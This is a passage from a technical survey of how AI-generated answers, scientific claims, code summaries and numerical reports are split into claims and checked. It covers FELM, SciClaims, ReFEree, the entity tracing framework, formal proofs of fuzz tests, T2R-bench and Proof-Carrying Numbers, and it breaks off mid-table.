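For *FELM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected 847 answers from ChatGPT and split them into 4,425 segments. The answers cover world knowledge, science and technology, mathematics, reasoning, and writing and recommendations. In most domains, a standard program split the text into sentences. Mathematical solutions and recommendations contain symbols and lists that such programs handle badly, so the researchers used ChatGPT to split those. They told it to make each segment self-contained and leave the wording unchanged.

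The researchers chose segments because users want to see errors highlighted in the answer itself, and an extracted claim may not match any stretch of text. A segment also keeps connecting words such as "because". But a sentence with one true and one false statement gets a single label, the problem FActScore's atomic facts were meant to solve.

Six experts, including some of the researchers, labelled the segments, since trials with crowd workers had gone badly. Two experts judged each answer and searched for evidence themselves. They agreed on 87.7% of the science segments, compared with 94.2% in mathematics and 81.5% in world knowledge. They assigned each wrong segment to one of four types:

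- A knowledge error is false or invented information.
- A reasoning error is faulty logic or calculation. All errors in the mathematics and reasoning domains belong to this type.
- Irrelevant content does not address the question.
- A "fooled" error accepts a falsehood or joke in the question. In the paper's example, ChatGPT agrees that New Year's Day 2023 fell on Friday the 13th.

Irrelevant content can be true, so a verifier given only the claim can't detect the irrelevance. Even with the question, the boundary between relevant and irrelevant is unclear. The paper's example of irrelevance is a reply to a question about a country where most people love playing rugby. The reply names New Zealand, where rugby is a national passion, and many readers would say that answers the question.

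### Error detection by domain in 2023

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find the wrong segments. They tested it without help, after it had written out its reasoning, and with passages from web pages that the annotators had cited. The last three columns of the table give F1 for finding wrong segments.

| Domain | Segments | Share wrong | GPT-4 alone | With written reasoning | With web passages |
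|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 532 | 27.6% | 40.2 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Science and technology | 683 | 14.8% | 19.7 | 25.2 | 34.7 |
| Writing and recommendations | 1,586 | 16.8% | 22.3 | 26.2 | 52.2 |
| Mathematics | 599 | 20.4% | 38.1 | 38.4 | not tested |
| Reasoning | 1,025 | 14.4% | 51.9 | 63.8 | not tested |

The web passages helped in all three domains that had them, most of all in writing. The dataset has no web links for mathematics and reasoning. Judging by the published percentages, GPT-4 alone found 12 of about 100 wrong segments in science. With the passages, it found 25 but also flagged 17 correct ones. For whole science answers, the passages raised F1 only from 36.4 to 38.2, while written reasoning raised it to 42.1.

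These gains probably overstate what an ordinary search would achieve, because the annotators had already picked the right pages. Even giving GPT-4 only the web addresses raised its F1 for writing from 22.3 to 46.5.

Science was the hardest domain for GPT-4 under all three conditions. Most of the reasoning questions were grade-school word problems, which GPT-4 could often solve itself, but it could not work out by reasoning whether a paper existed or an experiment had a certain result. The rarity of errors in the science answers can't fully explain the difficulty, because the reasoning answers had almost the same share of wrong segments.

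Chen and colleagues also tested claim extraction, with a prompt modelled on FActScore's. A segment passed only if all its claims did. On science answers, claim extraction raised the F1 of GPT-4 alone from 19.7 to 28.8, but lowered its F1 with web passages from 34.7 to 31.5. On writing answers, F1 with web passages fell much further, from 52.2 to 31.3. They did not extract claims from mathematics or reasoning answers because their sentences depend too strongly on each other.

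Explanations of mechanisms can have the same kind of dependence, but the extraction prompt for science does not address it. The prompt's worked example defines the diffusion model, which simulates how information spreads through a network. The resulting claims cover what the model is and what people use it for, and none gives a cause.

### Newer results on FELM

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest, and the questions were not especially difficult even then. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that two-thirds of the questions are grade-school mathematics, requests for recommendations or writing, or items from Quora and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

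A newer checker uses no web pages. In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) have several models answer reworded versions of the question. A judge model then compares each sentence of the original answer with these new answers. The checker's sentence-level F1 over all of FELM was 49.2, about the same as GPT-4's 48.3 with web passages.

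F1 rose to 56.1 when Claude 4 Sonnet judged all the sentences together. It found 86.7% of the wrong sentences, but only 41.5% of the sentences it flagged were actually wrong. It therefore flagged about a quarter of the correct sentences. The published scores combine all five domains, so they don't show whether science is still the hardest.

Like FacTool's votes on code, this check fails when the models share a mistake, which Goel and colleagues acknowledge. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, use only one answer and look for the two neighbouring words to which the model gave the lowest average probability. They report that this is competitive with methods that need several answers on seven benchmarks, including FELM. But it can miss a popular false explanation, because a model can write one with high confidence.

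In the most recent FELM result, from April 2026, Hittesdorf and colleagues applied their trained version of the coherent filter to 710 answers, leaving out the writing domain because its claims lack logical dependencies. The trained version kept up to 61% more true claims than the original repetition-based scoring. It can handle the mathematics and reasoning answers because it doesn't need self-contained claims.

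### How SciClaims extracts and checks claims

Ortega and Gómez-Pérez (2025) designed SciClaims for reviews of medical literature. It analyses papers, patents and news reports instead of chatbot answers. A small Llama 3 model lists the main claims in a text and then rewrites them. For each claim, a program searches 4.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The Llama model reads the abstracts found and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or contain too little information. Users see the relevant sentences and a short justification, but the system hides claims without enough evidence to judge.

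The improved extraction prompt asks for findings that are "testable and generalizable". A claim should state an outcome, a capability or an effect, not a method or an aim. It should also be concise, make sense without the original text and go beyond common knowledge.

The researchers evaluated the claims, which came from 120 PubMed documents, by asking a larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, eight yes-or-no questions about each claim. A claim had to pass all eight to count as correct.

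| Extraction method | Claims | Understandable alone | Passed all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence as a claim | 767 | 37.0% | 32.5% |
| Original prompts | 779 | 52.4% | 47.4% |
| Prompt with criteria | 516 | 59.3% | 55.4% |
| Criteria applied again when rewriting | 516 | 78.1% | 76.4% |

The improvement is partly circular, because Ortega and Gómez-Pérez derived the criteria in the prompt from the judge's questions. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims written by people, the original prompts barely beat simple sentence splitting, with an average similarity to the human claims of 0.725 compared with 0.721.

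Verification was less successful than extraction. The judge agreed with 65.9% of the final version's verdicts, and only about half of all that version's claims were both well formed and correctly labelled. Making claims more specific also made evidence harder to find. A useful abstract appeared among the top five results for 67.8% of the final version's claims, down from 71.4% with the original prompts.

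### What readers lose without methods and conditions

A practical reason to drop descriptions of method is that other papers can't confirm a claim about one study, such as "We recruited 20 volunteers." But methods and conditions also show how far a result applies.

In an invented trial, 20 healthy young men spent two hours in bright blue light before bed and produced less melatonin, a hormone linked to sleep, than they did in dim red light. A claim in SciClaims' preferred style would be "Exposure to blue light before sleep can reduce melatonin production", which its prompt gives as a good example. A reader can't tell from this claim whether the finding applies to older women or to ten minutes with a phone.

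The reader also can't tell whether there was an experiment. An extractor could produce the same sentence from a survey which found that people who use screens late have less melatonin. But such people may differ from others in many ways, so the survey would be much weaker evidence that the light is the cause.

The word "can" makes the claim easy to support and hard to refute. One positive study is enough to show that blue light can reduce melatonin, and studies that find no effect would not disprove it, however many there are. Without "can", a study that found no effect from much dimmer light might look like a refutation, although it would not contradict the original trial.

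A general claim also goes beyond what the study found. The result for the 20 men could be correct even if the effect did not occur in other people, so the general claim would fail Metropolitansky and Larson's entailment criterion.

The prompt allows claims to include conditions, and one of its good examples is that water boils at 100 °C "under normal atmospheric pressure". But it has no rule requiring the model to keep conditions, and its rules about being concise and general may encourage the model to leave them out. The evaluation would often miss such an omission, because the judge is given only the claim for seven of the eight questions. For the other question, the judge is also given the source text and decides whether it supports the claim.

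Rewriting can also introduce invented findings. The prompt's bad example for the same topic is "The study investigates how exposure to blue light before sleep affects melatonin production." It contains no result, so turning it into the good example requires a finding from elsewhere in the text. If the text reports none, the model has to drop the sentence or invent a finding.

### Why ice floats

Here is an invented answer to the question of why ice floats:

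> Ice floats on water because it is less dense, at about 917 kilograms per cubic metre compared with about 1,000 for water. When water freezes, hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open lattice that takes up more space than the liquid. The molecules are like dancers who keep each other at arm's length. This applies to ordinary ice at everyday pressures.

The answer has five parts, each of which calls for different evidence.

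| Part | Content | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Ice floats on water. | an ice cube in a glass |
| Quantity | Ice has a density of about 917 kg/m³ and water about 1,000. | a measurement, or a table of densities at stated temperatures |
| Causal statement | Ice is less dense because hydrogen bonds create an open lattice. | X-ray studies of the structure, plus comparisons or simulations that test its effect on density |
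| Analogy | The molecules are like dancers at arm's length. | none, though a teacher could test whether it helps or misleads |
| Scope condition | This applies to ordinary ice at everyday pressures. | density measurements at other pressures |

The observation follows from the quantity only given that a solid floats on a liquid denser than itself, a premise the answer leaves out. Most readers would supply this premise without noticing, but a verifier that checks each step against the earlier ones has to add it, as VeriCoT does with common-sense premises.

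A verifier would normally accept a chemistry textbook as support for the causal statement, since a textbook is enough to show that experts agree. But the verifier has to look for support for the causal link as well as for the two facts it connects. Suppose the answer had instead said that ice floats because of trapped air bubbles. An extractor could produce "Ice floats" and "Ice often contains air bubbles". Both are true, so claim precision would be 100% even though the explanation is wrong. Clear ice without bubbles also floats, which refutes the causal statement but neither of the extracted claims.

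Ice made from heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron, has a similar open lattice. It floats on liquid heavy water, but it sinks in ordinary water because its molecules are heavier. The causal statement that the lattice makes ice float is therefore accurate only for ice in its own liquid.

The scope condition belongs with the claims it limits. At very high pressures, water forms other kinds of ice that are denser than liquid water. A verifier that found this fact could reject the unqualified claim that ice is less dense than water, even though the answer was right about ordinary ice. Extracting the condition as a separate, fifth claim would not prevent this mistake.

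None of the extraction methods fits this answer perfectly. FELM's segments would keep the causal wording, but annotators would have to label the analogy as correct or incorrect. SciClaims would probably keep the causal statement and drop the observation as common knowledge, although the question asks about that observation. VeriScore's rules would probably exclude the analogy, which is reasonable for a factuality score. But the analogy can still mislead a reader, who might conclude that squeezing ice gently would make it sink, since dancers can let go and move closer.

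### Correcting scientific text as the model writes it

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, from July 2026, describes a system that is also based on matching each part of an explanation to its own evidence. One of the paper's examples is the statement that an object with a mass of 2.0 kg and a speed of 3.0 m/s has a kinetic energy of 9.0 joules. The formula ½mv² can come from a textbook, the mass and speed from the question, and ½ × 2.0 × 3.0² = 9.0 from a calculator.

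This system replaces doubtful claims during writing, whereas the coherent filter deletes them from a finished solution. It uses fixed rules to detect violations of physical laws, uses a language model to assess whether each new claim makes sense, and compares the text with any equations or images. The highest of the three weighted scores is the claim's risk. If the risk exceeds a threshold, which is meant to come from conformal prediction, the system discards the claim and continues from the ones it has already accepted.

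In the paper's example of an object on a slope, the system rejects the claim that the normal force does work. The normal force is the push of a surface at right angles to itself. The rejection is correct because this force does no work on a fixed slope. But when a lift rises, the normal force from its floor does work on the passengers. Whether the claim is true depends on the setting, so the check depends on the scope condition.

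The researchers tested the system on PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, and on three text or mixed benchmarks, including MATH. Accuracy is the share of correct final answers. Their validity metric measures whether the reasoning obeys scientific principles, and physicists did the annotation.

| System | PhyX accuracy | PhyX validity | MATH accuracy | MATH validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
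| GPT-4 | 45.8% | 76.8% | 42.3% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8% | 82.1% | 71.2% | 86.4% |
| Full system | 50.1% | 91.7% | 48.9% | 93.2% |
| Without the dependency graph | 53.1% | 92.1% | 47.2% | 92.8% |

The comparison models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores do not show what current models can do. On MATH, the full system had higher validity than DeepSeek-R1 but gave far fewer correct answers. Like coherent factuality, the definition behind the validity measure does not require the claims to answer the question.

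The results also give little support to the dependency graph. On PhyX, the version without it did better on both measures. The paper suggests that too much checking may lower accuracy in some configurations. Several figures are inconsistent. For example, the accuracy on mechanics problems is 52.3% in the text but 54.4% in the table, and the paper describes 73% as the reduction in violations in one place and as the share of invalid claims isolated from valid reasoning in another.

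The paper also offers a proof that early errors can't spread, assuming that every claim below the risk threshold is correct. Under that assumption, every claim before the first rejected one is true and well supported. But if the checks wrongly accept the air-bubble explanation of floating ice, the system will treat it as established and build the next claims on it.

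## Descriptions of code: FActScore compared with ReFEree

A description of a program is in one respect easier to check than an explanation of why ice floats, because the verifier can read the program itself. But a function usually relies on other functions defined in other files, so the verifier also has to find those definitions. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (April 2026) tested FActScore on descriptions of such functions. It agreed with human judgments no better than a model that read the whole description and scored it. Their own method, also called ReFEree, looks up the missing definitions and agreed with human judgments more closely.

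### Summaries with deliberate errors

A *code summary* is a prose description of what a piece of code does. Bae and colleagues collected 1,825 Python and 230 Java functions from 125 open-source projects. About 86% of the functions depend on code defined elsewhere. They told ChatGPT to write a summary of each function with at least one false sentence, because ordinary summaries contained too few errors for a good test.

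To choose realistic errors, the researchers had first studied 300 ordinary summaries by three models. Annotators found 384 errors in them, which fell into four main types. The examples below come from the paper.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 35% | A function that merges dictionaries also flattens nested ones. (It doesn't.) |
| Irrelevant context | 33% | The world sets its clocks by Coordinated Universal Time. |
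| Type | 15% | `return_package` returns a name as text. (It returns a module object.) |
| Name | 14% | A helper function has the name `should_exclude`. (It is `should_remove`.) |

The other 3% were minor faults such as repetition.

Three copies of ChatGPT, in the roles of editor, reviewer and original author, voted on a score from 1 to 5 for each test summary and on the errors in each sentence. Three experienced programmers then corrected the results. When people scored summaries from scratch, their scores matched the corrected ones in 89.5% of cases and never differed by more than a point.

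Some of the material is still questionable. Python's `inspect.getfullargspec` does retrieve a function's full argument specification, but the paper gives that statement as an example of a functional error. The function returns the parameters' names and defaults, not the argument values as the paper claims. In another case, ChatGPT revealed its own deliberate error by adding that the method it had just described "is actually not a real method" of the class.

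### How ReFEree checks a summary

ReFEree first builds a graph of the whole project. A program parses every file and records the classes, functions and variables as nodes. Arrows show connections between them, for example that one class inherits from another or that a variable refers to a function.

The program then looks up the names that appear in the function under review. If a name comes from another file in the project, the program fetches the definition from that file. If the name comes from an outside library, the program uses the library's documentation. Otherwise, it searches the file that contains the function. It doesn't fetch the definitions that those definitions rely on.

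A language model receives this information, the function and one sentence of the summary. It answers four separate questions, one for each type of error in the table, with 1 for "no error" and 0 for "error". The score of the summary is

score = (number of checks passed) / (4 × number of sentences)

One summary in the test set describes `iter_slice`, a function that cuts a sequence of bytes into pieces. The summary has six sentences, so there are 24 checks. The fourth sentence calls the function `slice_iterator` and is labelled wrong on name, function and relevance. The fifth recommends the function for streaming data and is labelled wrong on function and relevance. If the model's judgments matched every label, the score would be 19/24, or 0.79. The human score was 4 out of 5.

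This formula can be lenient. A sentence that completely misdescribes what a function does, but gets the names and types right and stays on the subject, passes three of the four checks. A summary containing only such sentences would score 0.75. Bae and colleagues tried weighting the checks differently, but the average correlation with human scores on Python rose only from 0.459 to 0.462.

### What splitting and project information contributed

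The table gives each method's correlation with the human scores, averaged over three standard measures. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Every method used GPT-4.1 mini. G-Eval prompts a model to follow set evaluation steps before it scores the whole summary.

| Method | What the model judges | Project information | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model judge | whole summary | no | 0.396 | 0.355 |
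| FActScore | atomic facts | no | 0.391 | 0.355 |
| G-Eval | whole summary | no | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| ReFEree | sentences, four checks each | no | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| G-Eval | whole summary | yes | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| ReFEree | sentences, four checks each | yes | 0.459 | 0.480 |

Splitting summaries into atomic facts did no better than the plain judge and took 9.2 seconds per summary instead of 0.3. This is understandable when the evidence is missing. If the verifier is given only a line of code that calls `return_package`, it can't determine whether the result is text or a module object, no matter how well the extractor has isolated the claim.

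Bae and colleagues attribute ReFEree's lead over FActScore (17.4% on Python and 35.2% on Java) to its sentence-level checks. But ReFEree also received project information that FActScore didn't. Without that information, ReFEree lost about four-fifths of its lead on Python and a third on Java. Nobody ran FActScore with that information, so the experiment doesn't show how well checking atomic facts would work with proper evidence.

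On Python, the sentence checks and the project information seem to work best together. Each alone improved only slightly on G-Eval's 0.400, but together they reached 0.459. On Java, the project information mattered more than the sentence checks, since G-Eval with the information did better than ReFEree without it. The full ReFEree beat G-Eval with the information by only 0.017 on 230 Java summaries, and the two were practically level (0.429 and 0.428) with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Checking each sentence also shows a programmer which one to correct. ReFEree's individual checks matched the labels about 93% of the time.

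More evidence didn't always help. On Python, going two steps through the graph instead of one lowered the correlation from 0.459 to 0.448. Bae and colleagues explain that summaries rarely mention such distant code, so it mostly distracts the model. ReFEree's error rate on the functional check was also higher for functions with more than ten dependencies (10.6%) than for those with none (2.6%).

The test favours ReFEree in two ways. ChatGPT inserted the same four types of error that ReFEree checks for, and the annotators could see the project information when they scored the summaries. A smaller test on 183 descriptions written by the original developers avoids the first problem. People gave these descriptions an average of 4.94 out of 5. The average score was 0.938 out of 1 from ReFEree, but only 3.04 out of 5 from G-Eval. ReFEree's correlation with the human scores was 0.304 and G-Eval's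 was close to zero, but the descriptions contained almost no errors, so neither correlation is very informative. This test did not include FActScore.

### Following each name: the entity tracing framework

Another way to divide a summary is by the names in it. *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) proposes an entity tracing framework in which each unit is a named piece of code, such as a variable or function, together with all the summary's statements about it.

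A parser lists the names in the code, and a language model lists those in the summary. The program matches the two lists and counts any name that occurs only in the summary as ungrounded. For each name that occurs in both, the program collects all the summary sentences that mention it, and a model checks whether they describe it correctly. The summary fails if it describes any name incorrectly.

In one example, the Java method `getJobID` only returns −1. A model summarized it as connecting to a database, looking up the job's ID and storing the job's status in a variable called `jobStatus`, apparently guessing what the method does from its name. Matching the names exposes `jobStatus`, because no such variable exists. The job ID does appear in the code, so only the second check can find that the summary is wrong about it.

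Maharaj and colleagues tested the framework on 411 summaries by seven models, which yielded 9,933 pairs of a name and its description. They inserted no errors, and annotators found at least one wrong description in 130 of the summaries (32%). With GPT-4 Omni as the judge, the framework reached an F1 of 0.73 on whole summaries, compared with 0.28 when the same model was only asked to list the wrongly described names. Each F1 is the average of the F1 for faulty summaries and the F1 for sound ones.

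However, the baseline is weak. A checker would have scored 0.41 by passing every summary and 0.24 by failing every summary. The simple prompt therefore probably made GPT-4 Omni fail nearly every summary. Gemini 2.0 improved less, from 0.42 to 0.64. For single names, GPT-4 Omni's F1 was 0.61.

A check based on names can also overlook errors. If a summary writes "prepared statement" for the Java class `PreparedStatement`, the framework may not recognise the name and may miss an error about it. A sentence such as "The results are in descending order" may contain no name at all. The judge also has only the function itself to check against, a gap that ReFEree's search fills. Several models accepted wrong descriptions of functions defined elsewhere because the names made the descriptions plausible, and almost all the annotators found such cases ambiguous too.

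### Reading, running and proving

Claims about code need different kinds of evidence, whatever the unit. `isSameLength`, a Java function in the ReFEree test set, compares two byte arrays. It returns false if both arrays exist and have different lengths, or if one is null (there is no array) and the other is not empty. Otherwise it returns true. The table shows four slightly shortened claims from ChatGPT's summary of the function.

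| Claim | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| The function's name is `checkEqualLength`. | reading the code, which has a different name |
| If it returns true, the arrays are both null or have the same length. | running it on null and an empty array, for which it returns true |
| It returns false for any two existing arrays of different lengths. | a proof that covers every such pair |
| It is commonly used in cryptographic applications. | none of these |

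Reading the code is enough to check names, declared types and many claims about short functions. Careful reading can even replace running the code, but people and models easily overlook unusual inputs. The published labels do not mark the second claim as an error. One could defend it by treating null as an array of length zero, and running the function cannot show whether that interpretation is right.

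A single run can refute a general claim but confirm it only for one input. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) check code comments by running tests, but Maharaj and colleagues object that this requires a working environment for the code. Such tests check the description, whereas FacTool runs a snippet on generated inputs to check the snippet itself. The difference matters when the code has a bug. "This method always returns −1" accurately describes `getJobID` even if the method was supposed to look up a job.

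The third claim covers far too many pairs of arrays to test them all. A programmer can confirm it for three lines of code by going through the conditions, but a general claim about a large library needs a proof that a computer can check.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Proofs about real software have recently become much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 22 October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

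The claims came from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. It can try only some of the possible inputs, but it can be turned into a statement about all of them:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

An assertion is a condition in the code that stops the program if it is false. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof checker comparable to Lean. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Nobody has to read them all, because the checker rejects any invalid step, as Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction*.

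EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the proofs' narrow limits. They cover 239 test programs, not every way of using the 123 libraries. Each program runs in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. The proofs do not rule out crashes on larger inputs or crashes that occur only when two threads interfere with each other. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the code first, so the proofs do not apply to older copies of that code.

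The proof would therefore not support a code summary stating that one of these libraries "never crashes". As with the advice to patients, the conditions have to stay in the claim. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that removes one of these conditions for one program. It covers an entire Linux program compiled for x86, a processor type that is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common in practice.

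A program that never crashes can still give the wrong result. A decompression program that returned an empty file for every input could satisfy the statement above, unless one of its assertions compared the output with the original. Proving that such a program works requires a definition of the correct output. OpenNET reports that Claude also produced such a proof in one case, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format.

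Most software has no such standard. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break the implicit rules of how a program should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can rule out such a bug only after someone has written the rule down. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that writing the rules down has become the main bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce, because a checked proof establishes only that a model of the code meets its specification.

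Turning a sentence into a specification is also a form of claim extraction, and it can change the meaning, just as translating reasoning steps into logic can. Models are now fairly good at it. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in Clever, a set of Lean programming problems.

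### Claims about purpose

The claim that `isSameLength` is common in cryptography may be true, but no one can establish it by reading the code, running it or proving something about it. ReFEree labels such statements "irrelevant context", as it does facts like the one about the world's clocks. Readers can confirm the fact about the clocks in an encyclopedia, but it doesn't help them understand the function. A statement about what a function is for, however, can be the most useful part of a summary, and it is wrong only if people don't use the function that way.

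Evidence of a function's purpose can be found outside the function, such as in design documents, commit messages, and the code that calls it. ReFEree's search collects the definitions that a function relies on but not the code that calls the function, so it would miss most of this evidence even when it is in the same project. It is therefore reasonable for ReFEree's model to mark a claim about the function's use as unverified, but not as false.

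Models can't always leave such claims out either. Maharaj and colleagues asked them to include the "business purpose" of each method in the summary, although the models saw only the code. For `getJobID`, an honest answer would be that the name suggests looking up a job but the method always returns −1. The method could be an unfinished placeholder or a deliberate default for other code to replace, and the reader could find out which only from its author or the rest of the project.

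## Numbers that can be recomputed: checks against tables, data and the text itself

A program can often check a number by recomputing it from a table, a database or other figures in the same text. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to identify exactly which quantity the number describes, because most sentences leave much of that unstated.

### The parts of a numerical claim

The invented sentence "Sales rose 12% to 4.5 million" describes a bicycle maker that sold 4,018,000 bicycles in 2024 and 4,496,000 in 2025. To check it, a verifier needs all the parts in this table, but the sentence supplies only some of them.

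| Part | Here | Possible mistake if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 12% and 4.5 million | there is nothing to compare |
| Unit | bicycles | looking up sales in dollars |
| Quantity | bicycles sold | using the number produced |
| Population | the whole company | using the figure for one country |
| Time | 2025, compared with 2024 | comparing with the previous quarter |
| Operation | the increase divided by the 2024 figure | dividing by the 2025 figure, which gives 10.6% |
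| Precision | whole percent, tenths of a million | rejecting 4.5 million because the table has 4,496,000 |

The sentence then breaks down into three checks. The 2025 figure has to round to 4.5 million, which it does. It also has to be higher than the 2024 figure. And the increase, 478,000 / 4,018,000 = 0.119, has to round to 12%. One check can fail while the others pass. If the company had sold 4.3 million bicycles in 2024, the 4.5 million would still be right, but the increase would be under 5%.

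Changes in a percentage need extra care because they can be stated in percentage points or as a relative change. If a company's market share grew from 25% to 28%, it rose by 3 percentage points, but also by 12%, because 3 is 12% of 25. A rise of 12 percentage points would have taken it to 37%. A verifier that compares only the digits can't distinguish a rise of 12% from a rise of 12 percentage points.

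*Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides checking a claim against a table into similar steps: matching the claim's terms to the table, extracting the values and calculating. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4o judged 82% to 90% of claims correctly in four fields, but it had also written those claims, which may have made them easier. On SciTab, an older public test, it judged only 55% correctly, hardly better than guessing. Newer models should do better, but a calculator can still do only the calculation.

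### Questions and code for each sentence: T2R-bench and MM-ReportBench

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *T2R-bench*, had 25 models write reports on 457 real tables, such as price statistics and sales records. They check the numbers in each report in five steps:

1. A program splits the report into sentences and picks out those that contain numbers.
2. A language model turns these sentences into questions to which the numbers are the answers.
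3. Three coding models each write Python code to answer the question from the source table.
4. A model groups the three answers by meaning and keeps an answer that at least two of them gave.
5. A model compares this answer with the original sentence and gives a score from 0 to 1.

Python does the calculation, but models write the questions and the code and judge whether the answers match. A badly worded question can make the check unreliable. In the prompt's own example, one sentence gives two figures for the Odysseys a car dealer sold, 116 and then 39. The sample question asks for the number of Odysseys twice without distinguishing them, so it is unclear which figure the code should find each time.

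The method also leaves some numbers unchecked. If the code fails or the three answers all differ, the claim doesn't count towards the score. The prompt for grouping answers treats a result of 0 as "Unable to Infer". If a report states that customers returned five bicycles but the table shows that they returned none, the coding models could all correctly answer 0 and the error could still go undetected. Zhang, Pan and colleagues don't report how many claims drop out in these ways, so the numerical score covers an unknown share of each report.

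The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 53.5 out of 100 for numerical accuracy. It reached 74.6 on single tables but only 28.4 on tables with more than 50,000 cells, some of which were too long for the models to read in full. The overall scores, which also cover content and style, had a correlation of 0.91 with human ratings. This supports using the benchmark to compare reports, but it doesn't measure how often the check misjudges a number.

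*MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026) adapts the method for reports that also contain charts. The three models write database queries instead of Python code, and a claim passes if at least two of the three results match to within 1%. The match is presumably with the value in the report, since results that only matched each other would not test the claim. Numerical accuracy is the share of claims that pass.

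The published scores combine numerical accuracy with coverage of the main findings. The highest was 59.4 out of 100, for DeepSeek-R1. On a sample of 100 reports, the scores correlated at 0.94 with ratings by business analysts, but this correlation is for whole reports, not single numbers.

Lin and Tang read 200 reports themselves and found invented or wrong numbers in 38.5% of them. Often the number was ten times too large or too small, or came from the wrong column. Such a number passes if two of the three models make the same mistake, as with FacTool's votes on code.

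### A source for every number: Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) requires the model to state the source of each number as it writes, so claims don't have to be extracted from the finished text.

Suppose a user asks how fast the Philippine economy grew in 2024. A program fetches a record from the World Bank's database. The record has an identifier and contains the indicator (GDP growth), country, year, value and unit. The model writes its answer and wraps the number in a tag containing the record's identifier. Before the answer appears, another program looks up the record and compares its value with the number in the answer, using a rule chosen by the application or the data provider.

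| Rule | When a number passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | it equals the source value | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounding | both values round to the same number | 6 for 5.7, at zero decimal places |
| Alias | it is the same value on an approved scale | 4,496 thousand for 4,496,000 |
| Tolerance | it lies within a set margin and has a qualifier such as "about" | "about 5.8" for 5.7, with a margin of 0.2 |

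A number that passes the check gets a verification mark, and one that fails gets a warning. Untagged numbers get neither. The display program adds the marks, so the model can't fake one by writing a tick next to a number.

Whether a number passes depends on the rule. Solatorio introduces the problem with a model that gives Philippine growth as 6% when the official figure is 5.7%, but a later example accepts 6 under rounding to whole numbers. The rounding formula would also accept 6.4, because it rounds both values to 6. The exact rule can flag a correctly rounded figure. In the sample application, the database returned 5.69201612823412, the model wrote 5.69%, and the program displayed a warning.

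A better rule might be to round only the source value, to as many decimal places as the answer shows. This would accept 5.69, 5.7 and 6 but reject 6.4.

The program needs no language model to compare the number with the record, but it doesn't check the rest of the sentence. If the model wrote "Indonesia's economy grew by 5.69% in 2024" and tagged the number with the Philippine record, the number could still get a mark. Readers would have to open the source details to notice the error. Solatorio acknowledges that users may mistake the mark for a guarantee that the whole statement is correct.

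Coverage depends on the model too, because the program can verify only the numbers that the model tags. According to Solatorio, early experiments suggest that models tag numbers reasonably often, but the paper gives no figures. It also leaves calculated values to future work. In the bicycle example, the model could tag the 4.5 million, but it could tag the 12% only if the database already stored the growth rate.

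### Checking a paper against itself

A verifier that has only the text can still check whether the numbers in it agree with each other. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) compared twelve AI systems that review scientific papers. One of the twelve was their own system, Skepthical, which has a separate module for numbers.

Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, first read the paper independently and list numerical statements to check. For each one, they quote at least eight consecutive words of the paper, copy the number exactly and choose one of eleven kinds of check:

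- the total of a table row, a table column or some other sum
- percentages that should add up to 100, or a percentage of a stated quantity
- a ratio, a difference or a rounded value
- whole numbers that should be equal, a constant that appears repeatedly, or a figure in both the abstract and the main text

A program keeps only the statements for which both models gave the same passage, number and kind of check. A third model, GPT-4.1, then reads the passage without seeing the number the others copied, and reports which number it finds there. If the numbers match, ordinary code carries out the check, for example by adding up a row and comparing the result with the printed total.

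Finally, GPT-5.5 reads the whole paper to look for errors that this process missed. The review marks these findings as not mechanically verified.

The repeated reading guards against misread and invented numbers, but it helps less if both models misunderstand what a number means. For example, if both treat a row of averages as parts that should add up, the code will add them correctly but the total will be meaningless.

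To test the systems, Zubeldia and colleagues inserted 45 numerical errors into copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 45 into copies of 15 machine-learning papers. The table compares Skepthical with a coding agent that could write its own checks and with a single call to GPT-5.5 with a 471-word prompt and no tools. Each cell lists the astrophysics figure first.

| System | Numerical errors found | False alarms among all its flags |
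|---|---|---|
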